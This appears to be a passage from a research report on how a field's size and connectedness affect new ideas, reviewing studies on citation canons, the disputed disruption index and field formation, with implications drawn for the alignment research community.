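Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, studied a problem that requires people to combine separate discoveries. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, 144 students in groups of six used six ingredients to look for a cure for an imaginary virus. The best cures depended on two intermediate discoveries. In some groups, all members could see one another's solutions. According to the review *Collective minds*, other groups consisted of three pairs that exchanged members twice during the experiment.

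*The pitfalls of knowing more* (ASU News, 2016) reports an experiment in which the success rate for the most complex cures was 58% in partially connected groups and zero in fully connected ones. People in the fully connected groups copied whoever was doing well, so they lost the variety they needed later. The partially connected groups were split into pairs that could pursue different discoveries, and members who moved between pairs brought those discoveries together.

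The task was well suited to showing the benefits of separation, because a group whose members all followed one route could not reach the best cures. If a problem has only one good route, separate pairs would mostly repeat one another's work. ASU News also reports the researchers' warning that small groups lose knowledge more easily. Separation therefore helps only if the groups are large enough to keep what they learn and exchange members or results often enough to combine it.

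Most of these studies treat communication as a way to copy solutions. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) also models collaboration, in which people work together to find solutions that none of them would have found alone. In its simulations, groups that only copy often do worse than individuals working independently, and they do better in sparse networks than in dense ones. Groups that mainly collaborate do better in dense networks. If members collaborate for at least one of ten rounds before they start copying, a fully connected group beats a group arranged in a line on both its best and its average result.

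### Headcount and connection

Boudreau and Lakhani varied how much participants disclosed, and the other experiments varied how participants were connected. All of them compared groups of the same size, so none of them tested the effect of doubling a group's size. Rosenstock and colleagues varied group size, but only for groups choosing between two known options.

Simulations of cultural evolution, which model how populations accumulate skills and technologies, are more relevant to the question. *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* finds that a fully connected population accumulates culture in proportion to the logarithm of its size, so going from 100 to 200 people adds as much as going from 200 to 400. When each person has more connections, the population develops its best innovations further but produces fewer different ones. *Cultural selection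 shapes network structure* separates the effects of size and connectedness more clearly. In its simulations, larger populations maintain more kinds of skill, while more connected populations maintain fewer but become better at them.

If the same holds for research, growth by itself should increase the variety of ideas, and more connections between researchers should reduce it. But growth tends to add connections when everyone in a field uses the same channels. If a group whose members all follow each other grows from 20 to 40, each member goes from 19 contacts to 39. If the field instead adds a second group of 20 that exchanges members with the first, it doubles in size while most people's contacts barely change.

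Alignment researchers share a few forums, funders and training programmes, each of which could narrow the range of ideas the field pursues in a different way. A shared forum helps newcomers find the best existing work, which makes growth much more productive in the model by Nunn and colleagues. It also shows everyone the same early verdict on a new idea, as in Zollman's complete network. But researchers may write papers with far fewer people than they read, so a shared forum doesn't make the whole field one dense network.

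Funders affect which approaches people can afford to pursue. If they all back the agenda that looks best, new researchers will be like the 80 extra crystallographers. But a funder can act like Kitcher's laboratory director and pay ten people to start work on a neglected approach together. Training programmes influence what people believe when they enter the field. Some of Zollman's researchers keep testing an unpopular option because they start with different beliefs. If every newcomer learns the same view of the central difficulty, the field loses some of that variety before anyone has shared a result.

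These results suggest that new groups should have time to develop an approach before they have to justify it to the whole field. They are not a reason for alignment researchers to stop reading one another's work. Partially connected groups succeeded in Derex and Boyd's experiment because the pairs eventually exchanged what they knew, and the most isolated networks in the simulations were extremely slow.

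Even that inference is tentative, because these studies mostly concern finding and adopting good solutions to a problem someone else has defined. The contest entrants could see their score after every submission, and the students' task had a best cure. Alignment researchers have no such score for a new problem framing, and part of their work is to decide what the problem is. The models also don't limit how much people can read.

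## Citation patterns in large and small fields

Researchers don't gain reading time when their field grows. Someone who reads 500 papers a year covers half of a field that publishes 1,000, but only 0.5% of one that publishes 100,000. Chu and Evans argue that this shortage of attention can keep new ideas out of a large field's canon. They tested the argument on 90.6 million papers from 1960 to 2014 and 1.8 billion citations, using the Web of Science database and its 241 subject categories.

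### Why more papers could slow a field

Chu and Evans expect that when papers arrive faster than people can read them, reviewers and readers will judge each one by how it relates to work they already know rather than on its merits. A paper that fits no familiar category is less likely to get through review or find readers. Authors respond by presenting their work as an extension of well-known papers, and avoid ideas that they can't present that way. New papers therefore disproportionately cite the papers that already have the most citations.

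New ideas may also compete with one another for attention. "Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science" compares a field to a pile of sand. If grains fall one at a time and the pile settles in between, a single grain can sometimes set off an avalanche across the whole pile. If grains fall quickly, small avalanches run into one another and none spreads far. Similarly, an idea needs time to spread from a paper's first readers to the people who read their papers, and in a large field other new ideas may draw attention away before it has spread far.

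From these two mechanisms the authors derive six predictions. In years when a field publishes more papers:

1. new papers give a larger share of their citations to the most-cited papers;
2. the list of most-cited papers changes less from one year to the next;
3. a new paper is less likely ever to join the canon;
4. the papers that do join it no longer get there by gradually building up citations;
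5. a smaller share of new papers disrupt existing work, and a larger share develop it;
6. a new paper is less likely to be highly disruptive.

### Results at three field sizes

The citation records matched all six predictions. The table gives the main results by field size. The two rows of counts, which the paper does not include, are its percentages multiplied by the number of papers.

| | 1,000 papers a year | 10,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
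|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's top-50 ranking and the next | 0.25 | not reported | 0.74 |
| Median time for a successful paper to reach the top 0.1% (papers from 1980) | 9 years | not reported | under 1 year |
| Share of papers with a disruption index above 0 | 49% | 27% | 13% |
| Number of such papers | 490 | 2,700 | 13,000 |
| Share of papers that are highly disruptive (top 5% of all scores) | 8.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
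| Number of such papers | 88 | 360 | 600 |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean the top 50 papers kept the same order from year to year. At 0.25, this year's order only weakly predicts next year's, while at 0.74 most leading papers hold roughly the same positions.

Electrical and electronic engineering shows how the distribution of citations changed within one subject:

| Papers published per year | Top 0.1% of papers | Top 1% of papers | Bottom 50% of papers |
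|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% of citations | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

The leading papers also stay popular for longer. In fields with about 100,000 papers a year, the most-cited papers on average see no drop in annual citations from one year to the next. Annual citations fall by about 17% for papers just outside the top 1%, and by closer to a quarter for those at the fifth percentile and below. At those rates, if each paper started with 100 citations a year, after five years a leading paper would still get 100, one just outside the top 1% would get 39, and one at the fifth percentile or below would get 24.

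In Axios' *New ideas are struggling to emerge from the sea of science* (2021), Chu interprets the quick rise of successful papers in large fields as a sign that their success is "predetermined socially rather than scholarly". But the analysis doesn't include authors' reputations, so a quick rise could also mean that many people recognised an important result at once.

### Disruptive papers in absolute numbers

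Large fields produce more highly disruptive papers than small ones, even though the percentage falls steeply with field size. A field with 10,000 papers a year produces about four times as many as a field with 1,000, but a field with 100,000 produces only 1.7 times as many as a field with 10,000. That last difference is 240 highly disruptive papers for 90,000 additional papers, or one in 375, compared with one in 11 in a field of 1,000.

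With size measured in papers instead of researchers, these counts give a scale exponent of 0.71 for all papers with a positive score and 0.42 for highly disruptive ones. The second exponent is a little below the 0.5 in the model by Nunn and colleagues, but it averages over a sharp drop, from 0.61 between 1,000 and 10,000 papers to 0.22 between 10,000 and 100,000. Exponents for researchers would probably be similar, since Dong and colleagues found that the number of papers rises roughly in proportion to the number of distinct authors.

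Disruptive papers also become harder to find as a field grows. Someone picking 500 papers at random would find 44 highly disruptive ones in the smallest field and 3 in the largest. Good recommendations would help, but people in large fields often choose what to read by citation count, which favours the canon.

The count of highly disruptive papers may be too low for large fields. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) shows that growth in publications and longer reference lists push disruption scores towards zero. This shift doesn't change whether a score is positive, so the counts of 490, 2,700 and 13,000 are less vulnerable to it.

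### Field size or the passage of time

The figures in the first table come from comparing many subjects over many years. Most subjects grew between 1960 and 2014, so their largest years are also their latest. A young field may try several directions until its members find a productive one, after which a canon forms and the field grows because the canon is useful. Growth and a stable canon would then appear together even though growth did not cause the stability.

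In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans test this explanation for the stability of the top 50. Their regression compares each subject with itself across years and controls for the calendar year. In this regression, a tenfold increase in papers raises the rank correlation by only 0.09, about as much as 15 years of maturation. The estimate barely changes when each year is given its own effect.

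In the raw figures, the correlation rises by 0.49 between fields of 1,000 papers and fields of 100,000, or about 0.245 for each tenfold increase. The controlled effect is just over a third of that. On this estimate, a field that started with a correlation of 0.25 and grew a hundredfold would reach about 0.43 through growth alone, well short of the 0.74 in the raw figures. The rest of the difference comes from the passage of time and lasting differences between subjects.

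Axios reports that, according to the authors, field size still has the strongest effect. For the rank correlation, this holds only for fields growing faster than about 17% a year, the rate at which a field grows tenfold in 15 years. A field growing by 5% a year takes 47 years to grow tenfold, and over that period time adds about 0.28 to the correlation, three times as much as growth does. But a field that doubles every two years grows tenfold in less than seven years, during which time adds only 0.04. Size would therefore matter more than age in a field growing as fast as alignment, if the estimate applies to such rapid growth.

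Chu and Evans acknowledge that they can't rule out the alternative explanation directly. They doubt that a field's first canon could remain the best basis for research for many decades, and they note that a field's size isn't always closely correlated with time. In biochemistry and molecular biology, for example, the correlation between the calendar year and the logarithm of the number of papers is only 0.32, yet the citation patterns are much the same as in other fields.

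The supplement has no equivalent regression for disruption scores, so it doesn't show how much of their decline is due to size. Size might account for the same fraction of the fall in highly disruptive papers, on a logarithmic scale, as it does of the rise in rank correlation. In that case, a field of 100,000 papers would produce about 3,300 highly disruptive ones instead of 600, and the exponent would be about 0.8 instead of 0.42. This is only an illustration, but it shows why the raw counts are a poor estimate of the effect of growth on a field.

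### Whether experienced researchers behave differently

Overload might not affect established researchers. They learned the subject when it was smaller, know the literature better and may find it easier to publish without citing famous papers. If so, those papers would gain citations mainly because newcomers replaced established researchers.

Chu and Evans followed individual authors in electrical and electronic engineering, the largest subject in their data. When the field is ten times larger, a citation by the same author is about 2 percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 1% by citations, and about 2 points less likely to go to one in the bottom half. Experienced researchers therefore also concentrate their citations on the most-cited papers as a field grows. Retaining them won't prevent this effect in a field with too many papers, although it may help in other ways.

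When the regression includes differences between authors as well as changes within individuals, the increase for the top 1% is about 6 points, and differences between authors account for roughly two thirds of it. These differences have little to do with the size of the field when each person joined, which has an effect 16 to 30 times smaller than that of the field's current size. They may arise because people who publish in large fields work on more conventional problems, but the regressions can't confirm this.

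Peer review provides more direct evidence of overload. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 73,089 reviews of conference submissions, mostly in AI, and found that reviewers' confidence in their judgements fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025. They suggest that conferences now rely on more inexperienced reviewers and struggle to match papers with experts. But nearly all the conferences enter the data only in 2023 or later, so some of the decline may come from the changing mix of conferences.

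### How much is arithmetic

Some of these patterns could arise even if nobody changed how they read. Suppose two papers average 5 and 8 citations a year, and the actual numbers vary randomly around those averages. The less popular paper will get more citations about one year in six. If the field grows and the averages become 50 and 80, this will happen in less than 1% of years. The ranking becomes more stable because random variation is smaller relative to the average when counts are larger.

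Blumm, Ghoshal and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamics of Ranking Processes in Complex Systems*, found a similar pattern in six kinds of ranking, including word use, company values and citations in physics. Items with a larger share of the total typically changed less in proportion to their size. Controlling for the calendar year doesn't remove this effect, because citation counts rise with the size of the field. Even the modest 0.09 may therefore overstate how much growth changes researchers' behaviour.

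Low counts could also explain part of the change in electrical engineering. At 10,000 papers a year, the bottom half received 43.7% of citations, which is close to an equal share. This would happen if almost every paper in the ranking had received one citation that year, the fewest a cited paper can have. Shares can only become unequal when some papers receive more than one.

The top 1% also contains more papers in a larger field. If the number of papers in the ranking grew tenfold along with annual output, so did the number in the top 1%. Their combined share of citations only doubled, so the average share per paper would have fallen by about 80%. Citations may have become more unequal, but researchers were not concentrating them on the same small number of papers.

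Older papers have also had longer to collect citations. The essay *Science is getting harder* points out that this could make it harder to enter the top 0.1% even if discoveries stayed the same size. Chu and Evans reduce this problem by counting each year's citations separately, so a paper can't keep its place through citations from decades ago.

### Stable canons in fields that still progress

A field can keep producing new ideas while its list of most-cited papers stays the same. Chu and Evans give the example of molecular biology, where a 1976 paper on measuring the amount of protein in a sample has been the most cited every year since 1982. Biologists have kept citing it through a period of great progress, much as they might keep using the same kind of microscope.

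Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021) considers whether such methods papers could explain the results more generally. An earlier analysis of the 100 most-cited papers in science had ranked a 1951 paper on another protein test first. But the article rejects this explanation for physics, because the leading papers in the journal *Applied Physics Letters* are not about methods. One of them helped Shuji Nakamura win a share of a Nobel Prize for developing the blue LED. For other subjects the objection remains strong, since the top-50 correlation does not distinguish a shared tool from a theory that nobody dares to challenge.

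Progress could also take place within subfields that the data combine. Suppose a subject with 100,000 papers a year consists of 100 subfields of 1,000 papers each, and researchers seldom read work from outside their own subfield. Each subfield's leading theories could change regularly while the subject's 50 most-cited papers covered statistical methods and instruments used in all of them. Chu and Evans acknowledge this possibility and say that testing it would require classifying papers more precisely, but they reply that their subjects correspond closely to real journals and departments, which set reading lists and decide promotions. The economist Joshua Graff Zivin told Axios that it's still unclear how to define fields, since they can merge into one another.

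The disruption scores are some evidence against the objection, because they are based on each paper's own references and so don't depend on how fields are divided. If large subjects were collections of independent small fields, about half of their papers should have positive scores, as in other small fields, but only 13% do. However, large subjects also tend to be recent, so something else that changed over time could have lowered their scores.

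*Disruptive papers in science are losing impact* (Zeng, Fan and colleagues, 2023) compares subfields of physics using 482,566 papers from the American Physical Society's journals, where authors choose codes to identify their papers' subfields. In larger subfields, the top 1% of papers generally received a larger share of citations, and the more disruptive half of papers tended to attract fewer citations than average. The pattern therefore also holds among subfields within a single field. But the study measures a subfield's size by its total number of papers, which makes older subfields larger, so the comparison doesn't separate size from age.

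### The speed of growth

Growth itself, and not just a field's size, could stabilise a canon. In *The Gerontocratization of Science*, Houssard, Gargiulo and colleagues (2024) studied 16 disciplines from 1980 to 2019, mostly using another database, OpenAlex. In all of them, the list of the top 50 papers changed less and less from year to year, as in Chu and Evans's data. Citations also became more unequal, especially in disciplines that grew faster.

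They then simulated a literature in which only the growth rate varied. Each new paper cites ten others. Each citation has an 80% chance of going to a paper that already has citations, with popular papers more likely to receive it. Otherwise it goes to a recent paper that nobody has cited yet. Among literatures that had reached the same size, those that had grown faster had more unequal citations and a more stable list of leading papers. They suggest this happens because, when many papers appear at once, each receives too few early citations to compete with established ones.

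The simulated papers are all equally good, so no new paper can displace an old one on its merits. Houssard and colleagues also say they can't tell how much of the real trend is due to growth rather than other causes, such as search engines that recommend popular papers. More encouragingly, the share of papers in their data with no citations after two years fell in every discipline, so new work was finding at least some readers.

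### Fast growth in AI research

Research on AI is closer to alignment than most of the 241 subjects, and it doesn't fit the theory well. In *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, Nguyen and Eger (2024) counted preprints on natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with human language, and found that the annual number rose about 32-fold between 2013 and 2022. The average age of the works cited fell from 10.9 to 6.2 years, and the share of references at least ten years old fell from 14% to below 4%. If growth had locked the field into its old canon, its references should have become older.

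The ages of references are weak evidence in either direction. A 32-fold increase over nine years is about 47% a year, and at that rate more than half of all papers are less than two years old, so even references chosen at random would mostly be to recent work. For the literature as a whole, by contrast, *Sic Transit Gloria Manuscriptum* (2015) found that the share of citations to older papers was rising because ever more papers were becoming old. Citations to a fixed set of papers clearly faded with time.

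A field can also replace its canon quickly and still concentrate on a few ideas. Lu and colleagues measured how unequally authors spread their attention across keywords in 7.2 million computer science papers. They used the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for complete equality to 1 for extreme concentration. The keyword coefficient stayed near 0.26 from 1990 until 2017, then rose to 0.33 within eight years. Citation inequality rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 over roughly the same period.

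The timing is hard to explain by size alone, because computer science had been growing for decades without its keywords becoming more concentrated. Concentration began to rise in the year that researchers introduced the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. A major success can attract newcomers and also lead people to cite the same papers, so it may have caused both the growth and the concentration. In a field like this, entrenchment may mean that researchers rush towards the latest successful approach and have little loyalty to older work.

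Ma, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?*, report a less gloomy result for seven AI conferences from 2014 to 2024. They divided each year's growth in citations by that year's growth in accepted papers. The ratio declined over time, which they interpret as a failure of impact to keep up with expansion, but its average at each conference was between 1.46 and 2.34, so citations grew faster than papers on average. This is weak evidence about new ideas, though, because a growing field also has more authors to cite papers.

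### Reducing the pressure on readers

Chu and Evans consider it impractical to close journals or employ fewer scientists. They recommend that leading journals reserve space for work outside the canon, and that universities reward fewer, deeper papers. Since their theory concerns the number of papers competing for attention, a field could reduce the problem by hiring people without expecting each to publish several papers a year. They warn that limiting papers without other changes could backfire, because authors might use their few opportunities on safe extensions of well-known work.

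Asking prolific authors to review more papers, as several AI conferences now do, could have a similar drawback. Lu and colleagues simulated 100 scientists, five of whom submitted far more papers than the rest. The more strongly the rules tied reviewing duties to submissions, the more the accepted papers clustered around the tastes of those five. Lu and colleagues chose the model's settings by hand, so they present this as an illustration of what could happen.

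## Disruption scores, title phrases and the life cycles of fields

Chu and Evans found that large fields publish a smaller share of disruptive papers than small ones. Nearly every field grew during the twentieth century, so if growth entrenches existing ideas, disruption scores should also have fallen over time. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) reported such a fall across science and technology in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*. Other researchers have since argued that much of the fall comes from faulty data and a faulty index.

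### The reported decline

Park, Leahey and Funk calculated the index for about 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010, counting citations from the five years after publication. According to their preprint, *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), the average score fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. Scores for US patents also fell, for example from an average of 0.38 to 0.03 in drugs and medicine between 1980 and 2010. The steepest falls came in the early decades.

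An important paper can have a low disruption score. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62 because it replaced earlier models. Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's 1965 paper on a method for calculating electronic structure scores −0.22 because it made earlier theorems more useful and people went on citing them. Both papers describe work that won a Nobel Prize.

Park and colleagues point to how researchers use the literature, rather than the amount of knowledge itself, to explain the decline in disruption. In their regressions, papers were more disruptive when their field had accumulated more papers, although the opposite held for patents. Over the decades, researchers gave a growing share of their citations to the most-cited 1% of papers, cited their own work more often and relied on older publications. Park and colleagues suggest that scientists may spend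 too much time writing and too little reading.

### Papers without references

A paper with no recorded references scores exactly 1 as soon as anyone cites it, as in the earlier example of the missing forum posts. A database that loses an ordinary paper's reference list therefore makes the paper look maximally disruptive.

*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) reports that the original data contained 972,161 papers with a disruption score of exactly 1. A bug in the plotting software had left them out of the published histogram, but they still counted towards the averages. They make up 4.3% of the papers, so they alone add 0.043 to the overall average, slightly more than the average itself (0.040).

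A few such papers can produce a steep decline. Suppose the share of a field's papers with no recorded references falls from 20% in 1945 to 2% in 2010, and all other papers score 0.01 in both years. The average score falls from 0.21 to 0.03 solely because fewer papers lack recorded references. When Holst and colleagues removed the papers that scored 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents. They also looked up 100 papers that another database, SciSciNet, listed without references, and found that 93 did have references.

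In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), Park, Leahey and Funk reply that SciSciNet is a poor guide to their own data. Of the 100 papers, 48 were also in the Web of Science, which listed references for 45 of them, and the original study had excluded the other three. About a fifth of the critics' SciSciNet sample was not research, including editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides, which have no references. Park, Leahey and Funk also defend keeping papers that really cite nothing, such as Dennis Gabor's on the invention of holography, because a paper that opens a new subject may have no earlier work to cite.

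This reply makes it less likely that database errors caused most of the perfect scores in the original study, but a small group of papers with perfect scores still dominates the averages.

The authors then applied the critics' statistical adjustment for papers without references. The average score still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, close to the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel Prize-winning one (0.131). Before adjustment, it fell by 0.48 in the social sciences and 0.36 in the physical sciences, so the adjusted decline is only about a fifth as large. The adjustment also covers other changes, such as longer reference lists, so missing references may not account for all of the difference.

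Both sides can therefore describe similar numbers in opposite ways. *Nature* published the critique and the reply on the same day in August 2026. VUB, the Brussels university where the critics work, announced that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, while INSEAD, the business school where Michael Park works, announced that the decline remains and is large. By then the critics had softened their title from artefacts "are the hidden drivers" of the decline to artefacts "can partially drive" it.

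### Longer reference lists

Even complete reference lists are a problem, because they have become much longer. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020, according to Petersen and colleagues. Each additional reference tends to raise nₖ.

In the basic example from the start of the report, nᵢ was 10, nⱼ was 5 and nₖ was 25, so D was 5/40, or 0.125. Suppose the paper had cited more background work, and nₖ were 85. D would then be 5/100, or 0.05. That is 60% lower, even though the same number of later papers cite the paper and the same number of those cite none of its references. In practice D would probably fall further, because a longer reference list also makes it more likely that a later paper citing this one will cite one of its references too. If this moved just two papers from nᵢ to nⱼ, D would be (8 − 7)/100, or 0.01.

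To test the effect, Petersen and colleagues compared ordinary articles in the journal *PNAS* with those in *PNAS Plus*, a longer online format with longer reference lists. They present the comparison as evidence that longer lists lower the score. They also analysed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, controlling for such changes, and found a slight rise in disruption after 2005. They consider the trend too small to matter for science policy.

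One way to avoid the problem is to drop nₖ from the formula, so that the score depends only on the balance between nᵢ and nⱼ. Park, Leahey and Funk used this version to compare the real citation network with random ones in which every paper kept its number of references and citations. The score declined in the real network but stayed flat in the random ones, which is their best evidence that something changed besides the length of reference lists. Petersen and colleagues object that habits such as self-citation can still lower this version of the score by raising nⱼ.

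### How much weight the scores can bear

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies with evidence on the trend, most of which report a decline. Three of its five authors are Park, Leahey and Funk, and the list includes their original paper, their reply to the critics and the critique by Holst and colleagues. The critique is counted as evidence of a decline because its regressions still show a statistically significant one. Many of the other studies use the same few databases and versions of the same index, so a flaw in the databases or the index could affect dozens of them.

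Some entries don't rely on citation data. One analysis of the text of US patents found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others cover car models, Brazilian dance music and Japanese woodblock prints. Missing references can't affect these results, but a decline in the originality of woodblock prints is weak evidence about research communities.

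A more fundamental objection is that the index measures citation habits and has little to do with new ideas. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that a paper with only three relevant later papers can score (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33, which is higher than the average for Nobel Prize-winning papers. When they reanalysed another team's data by country, Iraq and Nigeria had the highest shares of papers with positive scores, at 57.5% and 56%, while China had 26.9%. The ten countries with the highest shares had an average of 2,608 authors, compared with 40,348 for the ten with the lowest.

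Larrègue and Gingras suggest that researchers in small or poorly funded systems may cite local work instead of the international literature. Something similar could happen in small fields that rely on poorly indexed literature, such as the forum posts in alignment. These citation habits could then explain part of the difference that Chu and Evans found between small and large fields, although the correlation across countries between the number of authors and the disruption score is only −0.20.

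In *Meta Morsels 3*, a round-up of writing about research on research, Curry (2026) described the dispute in October as not fully resolved and said a compromise may be emerging. Average scores have probably fallen moderately since 1945, because the decline remains after several of the corrections. It is much less certain that researchers also had fewer original ideas.

### Dilution and suppression

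Park and colleagues' most important finding for the effect of growth is that the number of highly disruptive papers published each year stayed nearly constant while total output grew enormously, even though the fields producing those papers changed. Wu and colleagues list a later analysis of 41 million papers from 1965 to 2020, in which the share of papers with positive disruption scores fell from nearly 50% to under 20% while the number of highly disruptive ones again remained stable.

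A stable number could mean that growth merely dilutes breakthroughs, so that the same number appear among more papers. It could also mean that growth suppresses breakthroughs which would otherwise have occurred, for example because reviewers have less time for unfamiliar ideas. And if ideas are getting harder to find, a field may need to grow just to keep the number from falling. Suppose a field grows from 10,000 to 40,000 papers a year and has 100 highly disruptive papers both before and after. The observed figures are the same in every row of this table:

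| Explanation | Highly disruptive papers a year if the field had not grown | With growth | Effect of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | 100 | 100 | None |
| Suppression | 130 | 100 | Loss of 30 |
| Harder ideas, offset by growth | 50 | 100 | Gain of 50 |

The right response depends on which explanation is correct. If growth only dilutes breakthroughs, a field mainly needs better ways to find them, and extra researchers don't harm its best work. If growth suppresses breakthroughs, hiring does harm that better search tools can't undo. In the last case, a hiring freeze would halve the number of breakthroughs.

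The true number may also have risen, because two errors in the counts would hide an increase. Papers with missing reference lists get a perfect disruption score, and they are more common among older publications, so they inflate the early counts. Recent papers have longer reference lists, which push more of them below any fixed threshold and lower the later counts.

The same problem affects patents, because the data start in 1976 and leave out early patents' references to anything older. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) criticises the original study's handling of such gaps and finds that the number of highly disruptive patents has increased since 1980, particularly in information technology.

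Counting breakthroughs can't distinguish dilution from suppression without evidence of how many the field would have produced at a different size. The best evidence would come from a field that suddenly gained or lost researchers for reasons unrelated to its ideas. If many researchers who wrote routine papers left and the number of breakthroughs then rose, that would suggest suppression. If the number stayed the same, dilution would be the better explanation.

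Researchers could also follow the people who were in a field before it grew. These people would produce fewer breakthroughs if growth suppressed original work, but not if newcomers only diluted it. Chu and Evans found that the same authors cite famous papers slightly more often when their field is larger. This shows some pressure on established researchers, but not that they have fewer original ideas.

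Another test would compare how equally good ideas fare in small and large fields. Independent experts could rate new papers without knowing who wrote them, and researchers could then measure how often later papers build on the best ones. If researchers in large fields built on equally rated papers less often than those in small fields did, that would be direct evidence of suppression. The test would need to run for many years, because original work can take a long time to get noticed.

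*Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* provides evidence of such delays and some support for dilution. It maps the concepts in about 34 million papers, linking two concepts whenever a paper used both. A paper opens a "gap" if it links two concepts for the first time and thereby completes a ring of concepts with unexplored connections across the middle. In 1994, for instance, Leonard Adleman used DNA molecules to solve a mathematical problem about finding a route through a network. This linked DNA computing to a branch of mathematics that had been only indirectly connected to it. Just over two years later, another paper closed the gap by adding a connection across the ring.

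Papers that open gaps are more disruptive than others. They attract fewer citations in their first five years but more over twenty. Only 0.84% of papers open a gap, and the share has fallen since about 1930. Fast-moving fields such as medicine and computer science still open many gaps, but such papers are a small share of these fields' large output, as one would expect from dilution. Their gaps also close sooner, which suggests that a large field can develop a new area quickly once someone opens it. These comparisons are across subjects, so they don't show what would happen if one subject grew.

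### Counting different phrases in titles

Another way to look for new ideas is to count the concepts that researchers write about. Park, Leahey and Funk tried a simple version of this, dividing the number of different words in each year's titles by the total number of words. They found that this ratio had fallen by 76.5% to 88% since 1945, depending on the field. But the ratio tends to fall as the amount of text grows, because additional titles mostly reuse common words, so the growth in the number of papers could account for much of the decline.

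Milojević (2015), in *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science*, avoids this problem by comparing samples of equal size:

1. Split each title into phrases at punctuation marks and at general words such as "study" or "method".
2. Shorten long phrases to their last three words, so that "low temperature scanning tunneling microscopy" becomes "scanning tunneling microscopy".
3. Take a sample of 10,000 phrases, or about 3,000 articles, from each period.
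4. Count how many different phrases the sample contains.

A field that covers more topics should have more different phrases per 10,000. Milojević applied the method to about 20 million articles.

| Field | Period | Time for annual output to double in recent decades | When the range of concepts grew fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics (American journals) | 1893–2009 | 16 years | From the late 1950s to the mid-1980s, then more slowly |
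| Astronomy | 1886–2010 | 12 years | From the late 1950s onwards, at a fairly steady pace |
| Biomedicine | 1946–2012 | 19 years | The 1960s |

In all three fields the range of concepts grew only a few-fold, while the number of papers grew 100- to 1,000-fold. The measure exaggerates this contrast because it counts the different phrases in a sample of 10,000, so a field that started with 2,500 could at most quadruple its count. The count reflects the variety in a fixed amount of reading, and a larger field may contain many rare topics that the sample misses.

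The timing of changes is more informative. In the 1970s, the number of physics papers stopped growing, but their range of concepts expanded faster than at any other time. The range of concepts in biomedicine expanded fastest when funding rose sharply and researchers arrived from other disciplines, leading to advances that combined biology with chemistry, physics and computer science. The biomedical case is encouraging for a growing field, although Milojević can't separate the effect of the new people from that of the money or of discoveries in molecular biology.

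During the Second World War, physicists published only a fifth as many papers as before, yet the range of concepts in a sample of a given size did not shrink. The war therefore did not narrow physics to a few topics, but physicists may still have explored fewer topics in total. We also can't conclude that the missing papers would have contributed little, because a sample of the same size would have been just as varied if physicists had stopped publishing at random.

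Large teams covered a narrower range than small ones. In physics and astronomy, papers by individuals and small teams were as varied as the whole field. The same number of papers by teams of ten covered 85% of that range, and those by teams of about 60 covered 60%. Papers by physics teams of more than 100 covered 35%. In biomedicine, where most research needs a laboratory, teams of three to five covered the widest range.

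Milojević tested whether large teams were studying topics that nobody else could by replacing some single-author physics papers with papers from larger teams. The number of different title phrases fell immediately, so the large teams were mostly adding repetition. A field that grows by enlarging its existing teams may broaden less than one that starts new small teams. But many large teams exist to run one expensive instrument, so splitting them would not necessarily produce more varied research.

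### How fields form

Averages over whole disciplines combine young fields with old ones, and a young field may benefit from growth in ways that an old one can't. *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015) studied the early growth of nine fields through their co-authorship networks, which link researchers who have written a paper together. These networks start as separate clusters. As a field grows, researchers write papers with people in other clusters until most of them belong to one connected network.

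Bettencourt and Kaiser treat this as the point when a topic becomes a proper field, with enough shared questions, concepts and methods for its members to work together. It can happen because links multiply faster than people. In quantum computing, co-authorship links grew as the number of authors to the power of 1.22, so doubling the number of authors gave each of them about 16% more links on average.

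The size at which the network joined up varied widely:

| Field | Authors when the network joined up |
|---|---|
| H5N1 influenza | 18 |
| Cosmological inflation | 114 |
| Quantum computing | 171 |
| String theory | 915 |
| Nanotechnology | 1,460 |
| Sustainability science | 6,285 |

Growth can thus help a field develop shared concepts, a kind of progress that disruption scores don't measure. But the critical size varies by field. Sustainability science needed about 37 times as many people as quantum computing, perhaps because it brings together researchers from many specialties. Alignment also draws on several disciplines, so even a large community of researchers may not share concepts. Co-authorship is also only an indirect sign of shared ideas, because people also write together when they work in the same laboratory.

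### How fields mature

In *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, Singh, Barme and colleagues (2021) studied how 175 fields changed after they formed, using 1.5 million arXiv preprints. Preprint authors identify their fields by choosing subject tags. Each field's share of the year's preprints typically rose quickly to a peak and then declined more slowly. The researchers placed the fields on a common timescale and compared the papers at each stage.

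| | Creation stage | Late decline |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of authors per paper | 2 | 4.5 |
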